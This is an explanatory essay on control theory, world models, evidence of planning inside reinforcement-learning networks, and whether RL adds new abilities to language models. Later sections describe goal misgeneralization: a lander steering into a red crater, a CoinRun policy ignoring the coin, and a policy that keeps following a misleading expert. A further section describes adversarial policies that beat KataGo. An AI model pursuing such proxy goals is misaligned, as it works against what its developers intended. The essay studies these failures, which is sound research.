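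Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always choose the same action in a given state. They called this mapping from states to actions a model of the system. In RL, this mapping would be a deterministic policy. A world model instead predicts what each action would lead to, including actions the policy never takes.

Their measure also ignores which outcome occurs. Suppose a house has a heater and a powerful cooler that stops at 5°C:

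| Weather | Heater on | Both off | Cooler on |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold day | 20° | 10° | 5° |
| mild day | 30° | 20° | 5° |

A regulator that turns on the heater on cold days and leaves everything off on mild ones always produces 20°, so the entropy is zero. The entropy is also zero for a regulator that runs the cooler every day. This second regulator ignores the weather, yet it is as good as the first by the theorem's standard. Richens, Abel and colleagues make the same objection in *General agents contain world models* (2025), that the supposed model could be a constant function. They don't consider a deterministic policy meaningful evidence of a model.

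### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a more informative result in 1976, the internal model principle. Suppose the heated room loses d degrees per step through an open window, so that

x′ = x + u − d

The rule u = −0.618x lets the room settle 1.618d degrees below the setpoint, a standing error like the one it left when the insulation failed. A larger gain would shrink this error but couldn't remove it, because the rule supplies no heat when there is no error.

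The usual remedy is integral action. The controller keeps a running total s of past deviations and uses it to adjust the pump:

s′ = s + x

u = −0.618x − 0.1s

The total stops changing only when x is zero, so if the room settles at all, it settles at the setpoint. With a loss of one degree per step, the two controllers produce these errors:

| Step | Degrees too cold, proportional rule | Degrees too cold, with integral action |
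|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 1.62 | 0.01 |

By the end, s is close to −10, and the term −0.1s supplies the one degree of heat the room loses at each step. If the window opens wider, s changes until −0.1s matches the new loss. An engineer could read the heat loss from the controller's memory, although the controller was given no information about the window.

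Francis and Wonham's principle generalises this for linear systems. To keep the error at zero against a class of disturbances, even if the plant differs slightly from the designer's description, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates them. Integral action provides this copy for constant disturbances, because s also stays constant when the error is zero. If the heat loss rises and falls with the time of day, integral action leaves a daily error, and the controller needs an internal oscillator with a 24-hour period to remove it.

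The required model covers only the disturbance, not the heater's effect on the room, so the controller can't use it to compare possible actions. If a small error is acceptable, the controller doesn't need even this model.

### Control without a model

Richard Kennaway has argued on LessWrong that ordinary control systems work without models. A thermostat has no representation of the weather, the insulation or the number of people in the room, but it compensates for changes in all of them by measuring the one quantity it controls. His argument draws on perceptual control theory, which the engineer William Powers developed to explain how people and animals behave. According to the theory, they act to keep their perceptions close to internal reference values, using layers of feedback loops, and usually don't need to calculate what their actions will do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly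 wrote in 1991 that the world is its own best model.

A controller with integral action arguably represents the heat loss in s, but s combines the effects of the window, the weather and everything else, and the controller uses it without predicting anything. If a model must allow a system to predict the results of its actions, Kennaway is right about thermostats. Their designers knew that switching on the heater warms the room, so they made the rule switch it on when the room is too cold, but the thermostat can't use that knowledge for anything else.

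The essay *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* explains when a model is worth having. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock in a pile that doesn't outweigh a reference rock. They could compare the rocks one by one on a balance, discarding any heavier than the reference and keeping the heaviest of the rest. Or they could weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and run the same procedure there. The essay calls the first method search in the territory, which includes thermostats and heat-seeking missiles, and the second search in a map, which includes route planners.

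The balance is less likely to mislead, because the spreadsheet adds errors from things like a drifting scale or a mislabelled rock. Similarly, feedback controllers often work well even if the designer's model was slightly wrong. But the person with the spreadsheet can weigh the rocks before knowing the question, then reuse the weights to find the lightest rock or a set with a given total. A commenter points out that the weights are no help if the task turns out to be finding the most beautiful rock. The same commenter cites Dennett's observation that a thermostat can just as readily control the water level in a tub or the speed of a car, and suggests that the thermostat has a map so abstract that it leaves out almost everything.

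In 2021, John Wentworth repaired the good regulator theorem by making it useful for the regulator to store information it can reuse. In his version, the regulator receives data and must store a summary before learning which of many possible games it will play. If the games are varied enough and the regulator stores no more than it needs, the summary must contain exactly what the data reveals about the state of the system. An ordinary thermostat plays one game that its designers chose in advance, so the result doesn't require it to store anything.

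### Recovering a world model from a policy's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about policies that can pursue many goals. Their policy receives a goal along with the history of events, as a robot might receive an instruction. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest sequence. The theorem assumes that:

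- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its probabilities stay fixed;
- some series of actions leads from any state to any other;
- the policy sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random;
- for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some next state. An observer who only asks the policy what it would do can then calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

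√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

To see how, imagine a faulty heater that lights with a probability of 0.7 each time someone presses the switch. The observer offers the policy a choice of two goals for the next ten presses: the heater lights at most r times, or it lights more than r times. The policy must commit to one goal by its first action. For r = 6, "at most" has a 35% chance of success and "more than" has 65%. For r = 7, "at most" has 62%. An optimal policy therefore chooses "more than" at 6 and "at most" at 7, from which the observer can infer that the heater's probability of lighting is between about 0.65 and 0.74. Longer sequences of presses narrow the range.

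For the same heater, with goals up to depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.07. With δ = 0.9, which allows the policy to fail far more often than necessary, the bound rises to 0.20. Still with δ = 0.9, the bound falls to 0.02 if the goals are a hundred times deeper, so even a policy this unreliable must contain accurate information if it sometimes succeeds at very long tasks. The bound can be too loose for rare events. If the heater has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploding, the bound at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 is nearly five times that probability, so the policy may contain no information about explosions.

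The researchers also tested policies that broke the last assumption by failing completely at some goals. In random environments with 20 states and five actions, the average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it decreased as the policies mastered deeper goals.

Short-sighted policies, which are evaluated only on the next state, are an exception. Someone who wants the room to be warmer one step from now needs to know that the heater is more likely than the fan to warm it, but not how likely either is. A second theorem shows that we can't infer anything about the probabilities from such a policy, even an optimal one.

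An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), proves that a system which makes nearly optimal decisions after a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. When the decisions fall only slightly short of optimal, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Suppose a system uses a thermometer to decide whether a furnace has failed, and someone moves the thermometer into the sun. To keep deciding well, the system has to know that the furnace affects the reading and not the other way round.

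This result seems to apply to agents as Kenton and colleagues define them, since such agents adapt when the effects of their actions change. But the proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, which excludes thermostats and most RL problems. Nussbaum's controller has no causal model, but it doesn't contradict the result because it handles only a few kinds of change.

### Does the policy consult its model?

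The 2025 theorem shows that an observer can recover a model from a policy's choices. Richens and colleagues say the theorem doesn't show how the policy uses the model, or whether the policy plans with it.

The heated room shows how far apart these can be. Suppose an observer knows that a controller is optimal when effort and discomfort count equally, but doesn't know the strength b of the pump, where x′ = x + bu. If the controller's rule is u = −kx, the Riccati equation gives

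b = 1/k − k

We can therefore infer from a gain of 0.618 that b is 1, and we would infer from a gain of 0.5 that b is 1.5. The controller contains accurate information about its pump, but it only multiplies the temperature error by this gain, so it can't use that information to choose a better action if someone reverses the pump.

Handling many goals doesn't necessarily change this. The faulty heater's probability follows from the policy's answers for eleven values of r, which a policy could store as a list, with "more than" for 0 to 6 and "at most" for 7 to 10. The proof needs only about n goals for each probability it recovers. A list covering every goal up to depth n would be enormous, so a network of limited size would probably have to compute its answers from something more compact. This makes an internal model more plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

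*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to policies that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. For these policies δ must be below one half, because a policy that always chose between two goals by tossing a coin would reveal nothing. The paper also gave more efficient questions for policies that don't act at random. With the faulty heater, an optimal policy would rather bet on three successes in a row (34%) than on one failure (30%), but it would prefer one failure to four successes in a row (24%). These two answers place the heater's probability of success between 0.68 and 0.72.

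Cifuentes's proof for hidden states gives another reason to be careful. After the first action, the best policy for the test goals can move entirely at random, because it will eventually reach every situation it needs. He notes that the only "reasoning" occurs at the first step, when the policy chooses the more likely goal. The policy could have perfect information about a probability and still wander without a plan. He adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

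Some of the disagreement comes from the word "model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists uses ranging from equations of motion to video generators. Richens and colleagues count any sufficiently accurate estimate of the transition probabilities as a world model, even if only an outside observer can extract it. Turner's test for an agent requires more, because the policy itself has to make predictions and use them to choose actions. To check this, researchers have to identify the model inside the network, change it, and see whether the policy's actions change to match.

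## Heuristics or planning inside trained networks

Researchers have done experiments of this kind on networks that solve puzzles and play board games, to find out whether the networks plan or have only a "bag of heuristics". A bag of heuristics is a collection of narrow rules, each tied to certain inputs, with no general procedure behind them.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that ordinary game programs use both look-ahead and heuristics, so the open question is whether a trained network looks ahead at all.

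Simple heuristics can beat a weak opponent without look-ahead. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes networks for Connect Four and Othello whose weights were programmed directly instead of trained. The Connect Four network won over 99% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, and the Othello network won about 87%. They lost all 1,600 games against a program that searched a few moves ahead. However, these networks had only a few rules, and a large trained network could contain thousands, so strong play alone doesn't show that it plans.

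### Four tests for planning

One test for planning is whether a network can handle new combinations of familiar things, as a searching chess program can once a game leaves the memorised openings. But a network can pass this test without planning, because rules about small parts of a board also work on new boards.

Psychologists use a test called devaluation to find out whether an animal acts from habit. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made the rats ill after they ate the pellets away from the lever. When the rats could press the lever again, it delivered no pellets, so they could not learn from new results. They still pressed less than rats whose pellets had kept their value. In a later experiment, Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing as before.

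A program with a table of Q-values would behave like the overtrained rats, because each value changes only when the program tries that action again. The searching program in the heated room, by contrast, could use a new objective immediately. Many frozen policies, however, have no input through which an experimenter could signal the change.

If a network does better when given extra thinking time, that is another clue that it may be planning. A planner can use the time to look further ahead or correct its plan, while a stored rule produces the same answer however long the network waits. But extra time also helps any other calculation that works by repeated improvement, including ones that don't involve planning.

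The most direct test for planning is to find a plan inside the network, change it, and see whether the behaviour follows the new plan. The experimenter has to check that the altered part represents the future. In the heated room, altering the controller's temperature reading would make the pump respond, but that reading represents the present.

### Sokoban without a built-in planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. Researchers often use the game to test planning because the player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

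In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind trained networks on Sokoban with model-free RL and no built-in search procedure. Their design, called DRC, has a memory laid out like the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square. Each layer updates a square's numbers using those of the square and its neighbours. The best version had three layers and ran all of them three times before each move, for nine updates in sequence.

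After a billion steps of training, the DRC network solved 99% of test levels it had not trained on. A rival design with a built-in mechanism for simulating the future solved 84%. The DRC network had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. When Guez and colleagues made DRC networks stay still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, the networks solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

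The networks therefore handled new combinations and benefited from extra thinking time, so they passed both tests. Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour, and asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Perhaps it shouldn't if the aim is to predict what a network will do on familiar kinds of level. But complicated heuristics could also explain the scores, and they might fail in different situations from a planner.

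### Reading and changing a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC network for information about its future moves. For each square, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.

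They trained linear probes to find the answers. A probe gives each of a square's 32 memory values a weight for each answer, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest total. It has only 160 weights, so it can't compute much itself. Probes trained on the network's memory did far better than probes trained on the board, which shows that the network had already computed something about its future moves.

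The probes' predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows that usually connects boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw routes on these maps grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some levels, a direct but impossible route appeared first, and then a longer one that worked replaced it. When they made the network wait for five steps, the arrows grew to match its later moves more closely.

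They then changed the arrows in levels they had designed with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and its weights for the required direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with weights from random probes.

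| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The player's behaviour followed the altered arrows over a whole level, so these interventions show that the network uses the information, whereas a probe alone shows only that it is present. However, the tests used 25 hand-made levels of each type, plus rotated and reflected copies, and each level had one obvious alternative route.

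Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder version of the test on standard levels that a player can't solve greedily. Their own DRC network solved 99.3% of ordinary levels and 76.6% of medium ones. A probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When they changed the direction the network represented for a box, the network's action changed to match in 49% of cases. At least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82% of cases.

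The network tended to resist changes that would have left a box stuck against a wall. When the researchers stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. A memorised sequence of moves wouldn't recover like this, although rules that react to each new position might.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the player sometimes walked in a circle before touching any box. When they made the network wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they instead replaced each circle with the same number of idle steps, the player then followed its original path for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels. The circles therefore seem to give the network time to compute. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, but finishing a level earns 10, so a short delay is worthwhile if it prevents an irreversible mistake.

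### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identified part of the mechanism that produces these plans. They found that particular memory values, which they call path channels, each stand for movement in one direction. A "right" channel is active on the squares from which a box will move right. Removing the long-term information in the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with only 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

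The network's weights extend a route one square at a time. If a box will move right from one square, it will land on the next square to the right, so the weights activate the "right" channel there too. Other weights extend routes backward from the targets. In an idealised corridor with a box six squares from its target, routes growing from both ends would meet after three updates instead of six.

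Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps so that an alternative can develop. When two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The weights that extend routes describe how a push changes a box's position, so they form part of a world model that the network learned from reward alone. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level when the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4.

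It is still debatable whether this is search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They couldn't find any representation of a plan's value in the network. The thinking time a level required also didn't correlate with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. They concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search in this sense.

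Bush and colleagues use a looser definition of planning, which requires a network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The network arguably meets this definition by erasing blocked routes. It is close to a planner by Turner's test, but it is unclear whether a stronger activation represents a better predicted result. The procedure isn't fully general. Unless its weights were adjusted, the network failed on long zigzag levels of 16×16 squares or more, however long it ran.

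### Look-ahead and caution in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose network guides a tree search, but the network also plays well without one. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported that the network alone looks ahead in chess puzzles. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the evidence and repeats the experiments on other positions.

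A typical puzzle has one winning line, consisting of the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. While the network is choosing the first move, it already represents the third. On puzzles the network solved, a probe could identify the third move with up to 90% accuracy. In one component of the network, a single connection carries information from the third move's destination square to the first's. Cutting this connection had an unusually large effect on how likely the network was to choose the correct move.

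Leela learns from games against itself, as AlphaZero does, so its training process as a whole is RL. However, the part of the network that chooses moves learns to imitate the results of a tree search, whereas the Sokoban networks had no planner to imitate. The chess results therefore show that a network can learn look-ahead from a search program, but they are weaker evidence about whether reward alone would produce it.

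Sandmann and colleagues also examined which move each layer would choose if the later layers had no effect. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer chose the correct move but the network's final output was different. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, so it did not cause the errors. The correct moves often involved giving up a piece, and the network usually replaced them with quieter, safer ones. When the researchers weakened the network's tendency to avoid the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

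This network therefore contains both look-ahead and heuristics, and the heuristics sometimes override the look-ahead. In some positions, it finds a checkmate in two moves but plays something else, so an observer could miss the look-ahead by studying only its moves, or find it and wrongly expect the winning move. Language models can behave similarly. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that they don't act on the deeper parts of the searches they write out.

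### Predicting a forager's path

Outside board games, the evidence is weaker. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained a recurrent network with PPO in ForageWorld, a simulated 96×96 grid. The player must find food and water while avoiding predators, and it restarts in a new arena each time it dies. Food grows in scattered patches that run low as the player eats and then slowly refill.

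The trained policy began by exploring in loops that led back to its starting point. Later it mostly travelled straight between patches it had already found, and it went more often to those it had visited recently or that had supplied more food. The researchers could use the network's memory to predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead with high accuracy. They consider this a strong indicator of planning, because they had trained the network to track its present position but not to predict future ones.

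Being able to predict future states from a network's activations is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because the same is possible with a simple controller. The rule u = −0.618x leaves 38.2% of the room's temperature deviation after each step, so a room that is 5 degrees too cold will be 0.28 degrees too cold after three steps. A probe that reads the current deviation can predict this exactly, even though the controller only multiplies that deviation by a constant and does not plan ahead.

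A forager's future position can be predictable even if it heads for a remembered patch out of habit. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that someone watching a forager approach food can't easily tell planning from a simple heuristic. Changing the destination or route represented in its memory, as Bush and colleagues did with a Sokoban agent, would be a better test for planning than predicting its path.

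### Many small rules in an Othello model

Even an intervention that works doesn't show how a network arrived at the information it uses. In 2022, Kenneth Li and others trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from records of Othello games. The training used no reward and didn't aim at winning, so it wasn't RL. Probes could recover the contents of the board from the network's internal activity, and when the researchers changed that activity to represent a different board, the predictions changed to match. Many people took this as evidence that the network had learned a world model.

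*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 LessWrong post, investigated how the model computed the contents of the board. In Othello, a player places a disc and flips any lines of enemy discs between it and another of the player's discs. The model appeared to combine many separate rules, each for a particular move and particular contents of a few nearby squares, rather than use a general procedure that follows each line outward from the new disc.

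Sandmann and colleagues cite a similar finding that language models can solve arithmetic problems with collections of heuristics rather than a general method. A network can therefore form an accurate representation of the world through narrow rules, and use it. This is stronger evidence against a tidy world model than against planning, since predicting legal moves doesn't require choosing good ones.

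### Beating strong Go programs

If a network fails in a way that no competent planner would, people may reasonably suspect that it has only heuristics. The best-known example comes from Go, where Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained programs to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where KataGo normally plays better than any human.

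The attacking program played ordinary Go so poorly that amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to escape. People can learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without a computer's help during play.

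KataGo learned by RL from games against itself and was using tree search when it lost, so it was a planner by any of the definitions above. The network misjudged the positions that the search reached, and the search wasn't deep enough to correct the error. The defeats therefore show that KataGo's heuristics for evaluating ring-shaped groups were unreliable, but not that it failed to plan. Likewise, one failure by a network without external search may reveal a bad heuristic, but the network may still plan in other positions.

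Better training has not removed the weakness. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and others tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the attack, training it through repeated rounds against new attackers, and using a Go program with a different network design. Freshly trained attackers beat these systems in 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively, mostly with variations on the same ring. The repeated failures suggest that KataGo was learning to recognise particular rings. If it had a general procedure for judging whether a group of stones was safe, a few examples might have been enough to correct it.

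### Pursuing the wrong goal without planning

Matthew Barnett, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, argued that a system made of heuristics could competently pursue the wrong goal. In *Malign generalization without internal search*, he describes a "switch case agent", which identifies its present situation and carries out the actions stored for it. His example is a simulated lunar lander trained with a landing pad that is always red. The policy might learn rules such as these:

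- If red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%.
- If red ground is to the right, run them at 50% and 45%.
- If red ground is directly below, run both at 35%.

If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, these rules steer the lander accurately into the crater. Barnett points out that the lander already locates the red ground correctly, so better information about its surroundings wouldn't help. The lander is a feedback controller that tracks the wrong quantity, like a thermostat placed too close to a fire.

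Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on mesa-optimisers, replied that such a system may still be an optimiser whose objective depends on its situation. Barnett compared the system to a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could invent an objective that this person maximises, but that objective would explain less than the instructions do. Barnett worried that safety researchers who looked only for an objective and a search would miss systems like his lander.

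Hubinger accepted that simple systems could fail as the lander does. He still thought a system would need optimisation to have abilities robust enough to be seriously dangerous, although he was uncertain about this. Barnett thought a switch-case system could become very capable by calling on complex procedures, such as one that finds the fastest route to Paris. Another commenter objected that finding a route involves search. Barnett answered that the search could work perfectly and the rule for when to use it could still cause the harm.

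*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, reports a failure much like the lander's in an RL experiment. The experiment used CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the policy still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often ignoring the coin.

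Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a loss of ability, such as when altered contrast corrupts the policy's visual input. In CoinRun, the policy kept its skill but used it for a different goal from the one the developers intended. The result doesn't show whether the policy planned. It could have followed a few rules for running right and jumping over obstacles, or it could have planned how to reach the end of the level.

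### Does variety force a network to plan?

A lander can rely on the colour of the ground because its training is so uniform. In an exchange collected in *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies*, Thane Ruthenis argues that stored rules would not be enough in a sufficiently varied environment. A network without room to store rules for every kind of situation has to work out new ones while it runs, so training would favour a part of the network that generates them. Ruthenis also expects training to aim this part at whatever earns reward, or at something close to it, and to aim it more accurately as the variety increases.

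There are about 17 trillion ways to put four boxes, four targets and the player on different squares of an empty 8×8 Sokoban board. The DRC network has about 1.3 million parameters, so it can't store a separate response for each layout. But it could still use rules about a few squares each, which is how the Othello model handles a huge number of boards.

The weights that extend routes in Sokoban are also rules about a square and its neighbours. They differ from an ordinary bag of heuristics because the network applies them repeatedly, each time starting from the result of the last update, so it can build and correct a route across the whole board. A network can therefore plan by repeating simple local rules, which means that planning and heuristics are not strict alternatives.

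The forum user cfoster0 accepted that a network in Ruthenis's environment would need to derive new heuristics. In another discussion, though, cfoster0 noted that researchers keep building narrow systems for tasks that had seemed to require general intelligence, such as spatial planning and proving theorems. cfoster0 also distinguished the structure training produces from the goal it instils. A varied environment might force a network to plan without ensuring that it plans toward the goal its developers wanted.

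*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that search takes computation and memory that a network could otherwise use for a better direct policy, so training with fixed resources may not favour it. Guez and colleagues found such a tradeoff with search outside the network. One of their larger networks solved 80% of the hardest Sokoban levels in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% but took ten hours. However, the circling player in Sokoban suggests that training can favour extra computation when a delay does little harm and a mistake does a lot.

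Variety in training helps only if it includes cases where the shortcut a network might learn fails. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an experiment in which a policy had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and learned to follow the expert instead of exploring. The researchers then replaced the expert with a player that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The policy could observe its reward, so it had the information to detect that following no longer earned reward. It kept following anyway and incurred repeated penalties, much as Adams's overtrained rats kept pressing the lever.

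## Does reinforcement learning give language models new behaviour?

The Sokoban networks started with random parameters, so any planning they do came from RL. A language model may have learned to plan from human writing before RL begins. RL would then be more like adjusting the gain of an existing controller than designing a new one.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Developers usually start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. They give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, usually working through it in words before answering. The program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the working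 looks like.

A common algorithm called GRPO compares each reward with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The advantage then multiplies the update, as the reward does in REINFORCE. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the problem has no effect on the model.

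In this form, training can reinforce only solutions that the model already finds by chance. One way around this limit is a curriculum, which starts with problems the model can sometimes solve and moves to harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

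### Impossible or only improbable?

A language model gives every possible next word some probability, however small, so in principle the base model could write any text, including every answer the RL-trained model gives. If "new" means previously impossible, RL never produces new behaviour.

A more useful test is whether the base model could produce the behaviour in a realistic number of attempts. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will succeed about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will succeed 12% of the time, so the whole solution is new for practical purposes even though none of the steps is. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the low odds of getting every step right the "multiplicative barrier" and argues that RL overcomes it by improving abilities the model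 already has.

Researchers measure what a model can do in several attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that RL greatly improves a model on one problem but makes it lose the ability to solve another:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, problem 1 | 5% | 90% |
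| Success per attempt, problem 2 | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 3.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The base model starts to outperform the trained model at 21 attempts, so the trained model is better for someone who needs a single answer and the base model for someone who can check hundreds.

In real experiments p is unknown. Researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one of them:

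pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one correct attempt out of ten, the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5, because half of the possible groups of five include the correct attempt.

### The case that RL only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare RL-trained models with their base models. They tested several model families on maths, coding and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally caught up with or overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows one 7-billion-parameter model as GRPO training continued on a set of competition maths problems.

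| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With 256 attempts, a model might guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the working for problems the base model rarely solved. On a set of school maths problems, the base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American maths competition with 30 questions, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

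Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. These solutions were about as probable as the base model's own more typical ones. They concluded that the base model limits what RL can achieve. By contrast, training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model raised its scores at every number of attempts.

Their results are better evidence that RL adds little than that it always removes some ability. On MATH500, an easier test, the models trained with each of the six RL algorithms they compared all scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts. On the harder problems, one of the six scored about half a point above it.

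*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a similar pattern in 29 school maths problems that a small model seemed to solve only after RL. The base model had failed them in the first comparison only because it always used its most probable next word. It solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average. Since these problems were already within the base model's reach, they provide little evidence about the limits of RL.

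### Does a lower pass@256 mean nothing new?

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can gain new solutions even while its pass@256 falls. If one of eight training attempts at a problem is right, and the true success rate is also one in eight, pass@256 is already so close to 100% that further training on the problem can't noticeably raise it. That training still narrows the range of solutions the model produces. On two difficult benchmarks, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

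Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others. Luck could explain some of the gains, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would provide no training signal on these problems, but they gave each wrong attempt a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, so each update made the model's usual mistakes less likely and left more probability for answers it rarely tried.

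A more refined version of this method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is only three more problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, it matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point. These results show that RL needn't narrow what a model can solve, but they are weaker evidence that it adds much. The experiments were also limited to one training set and models of around 7 billion parameters.

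### Longer training and more attempts

Mingjie Liu and others reported in 2025 that much longer RL training, which they called ProRL, could expand the range of problems models can solve. *BroRL* (2025) found that this training plateaued after about 3,000 steps. With further training, the average maths score rose from 61.69 to 62.08, then slipped to 62.02. Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512 brought the score to 62.85 after 134 steps.

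More attempts help because they are more likely to include a rare success. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a group of 16 has an 8% chance of including a correct solution, while a group of 512 has a 92% chance. But the gain was only about one point, and an average score doesn't show whether the model solved problems it couldn't solve before.

Some of the improvement from RL also comes from changes in presentation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the gain from short training to formatting, and finds that sustained training modestly improves reasoning.

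### Putting known skills together

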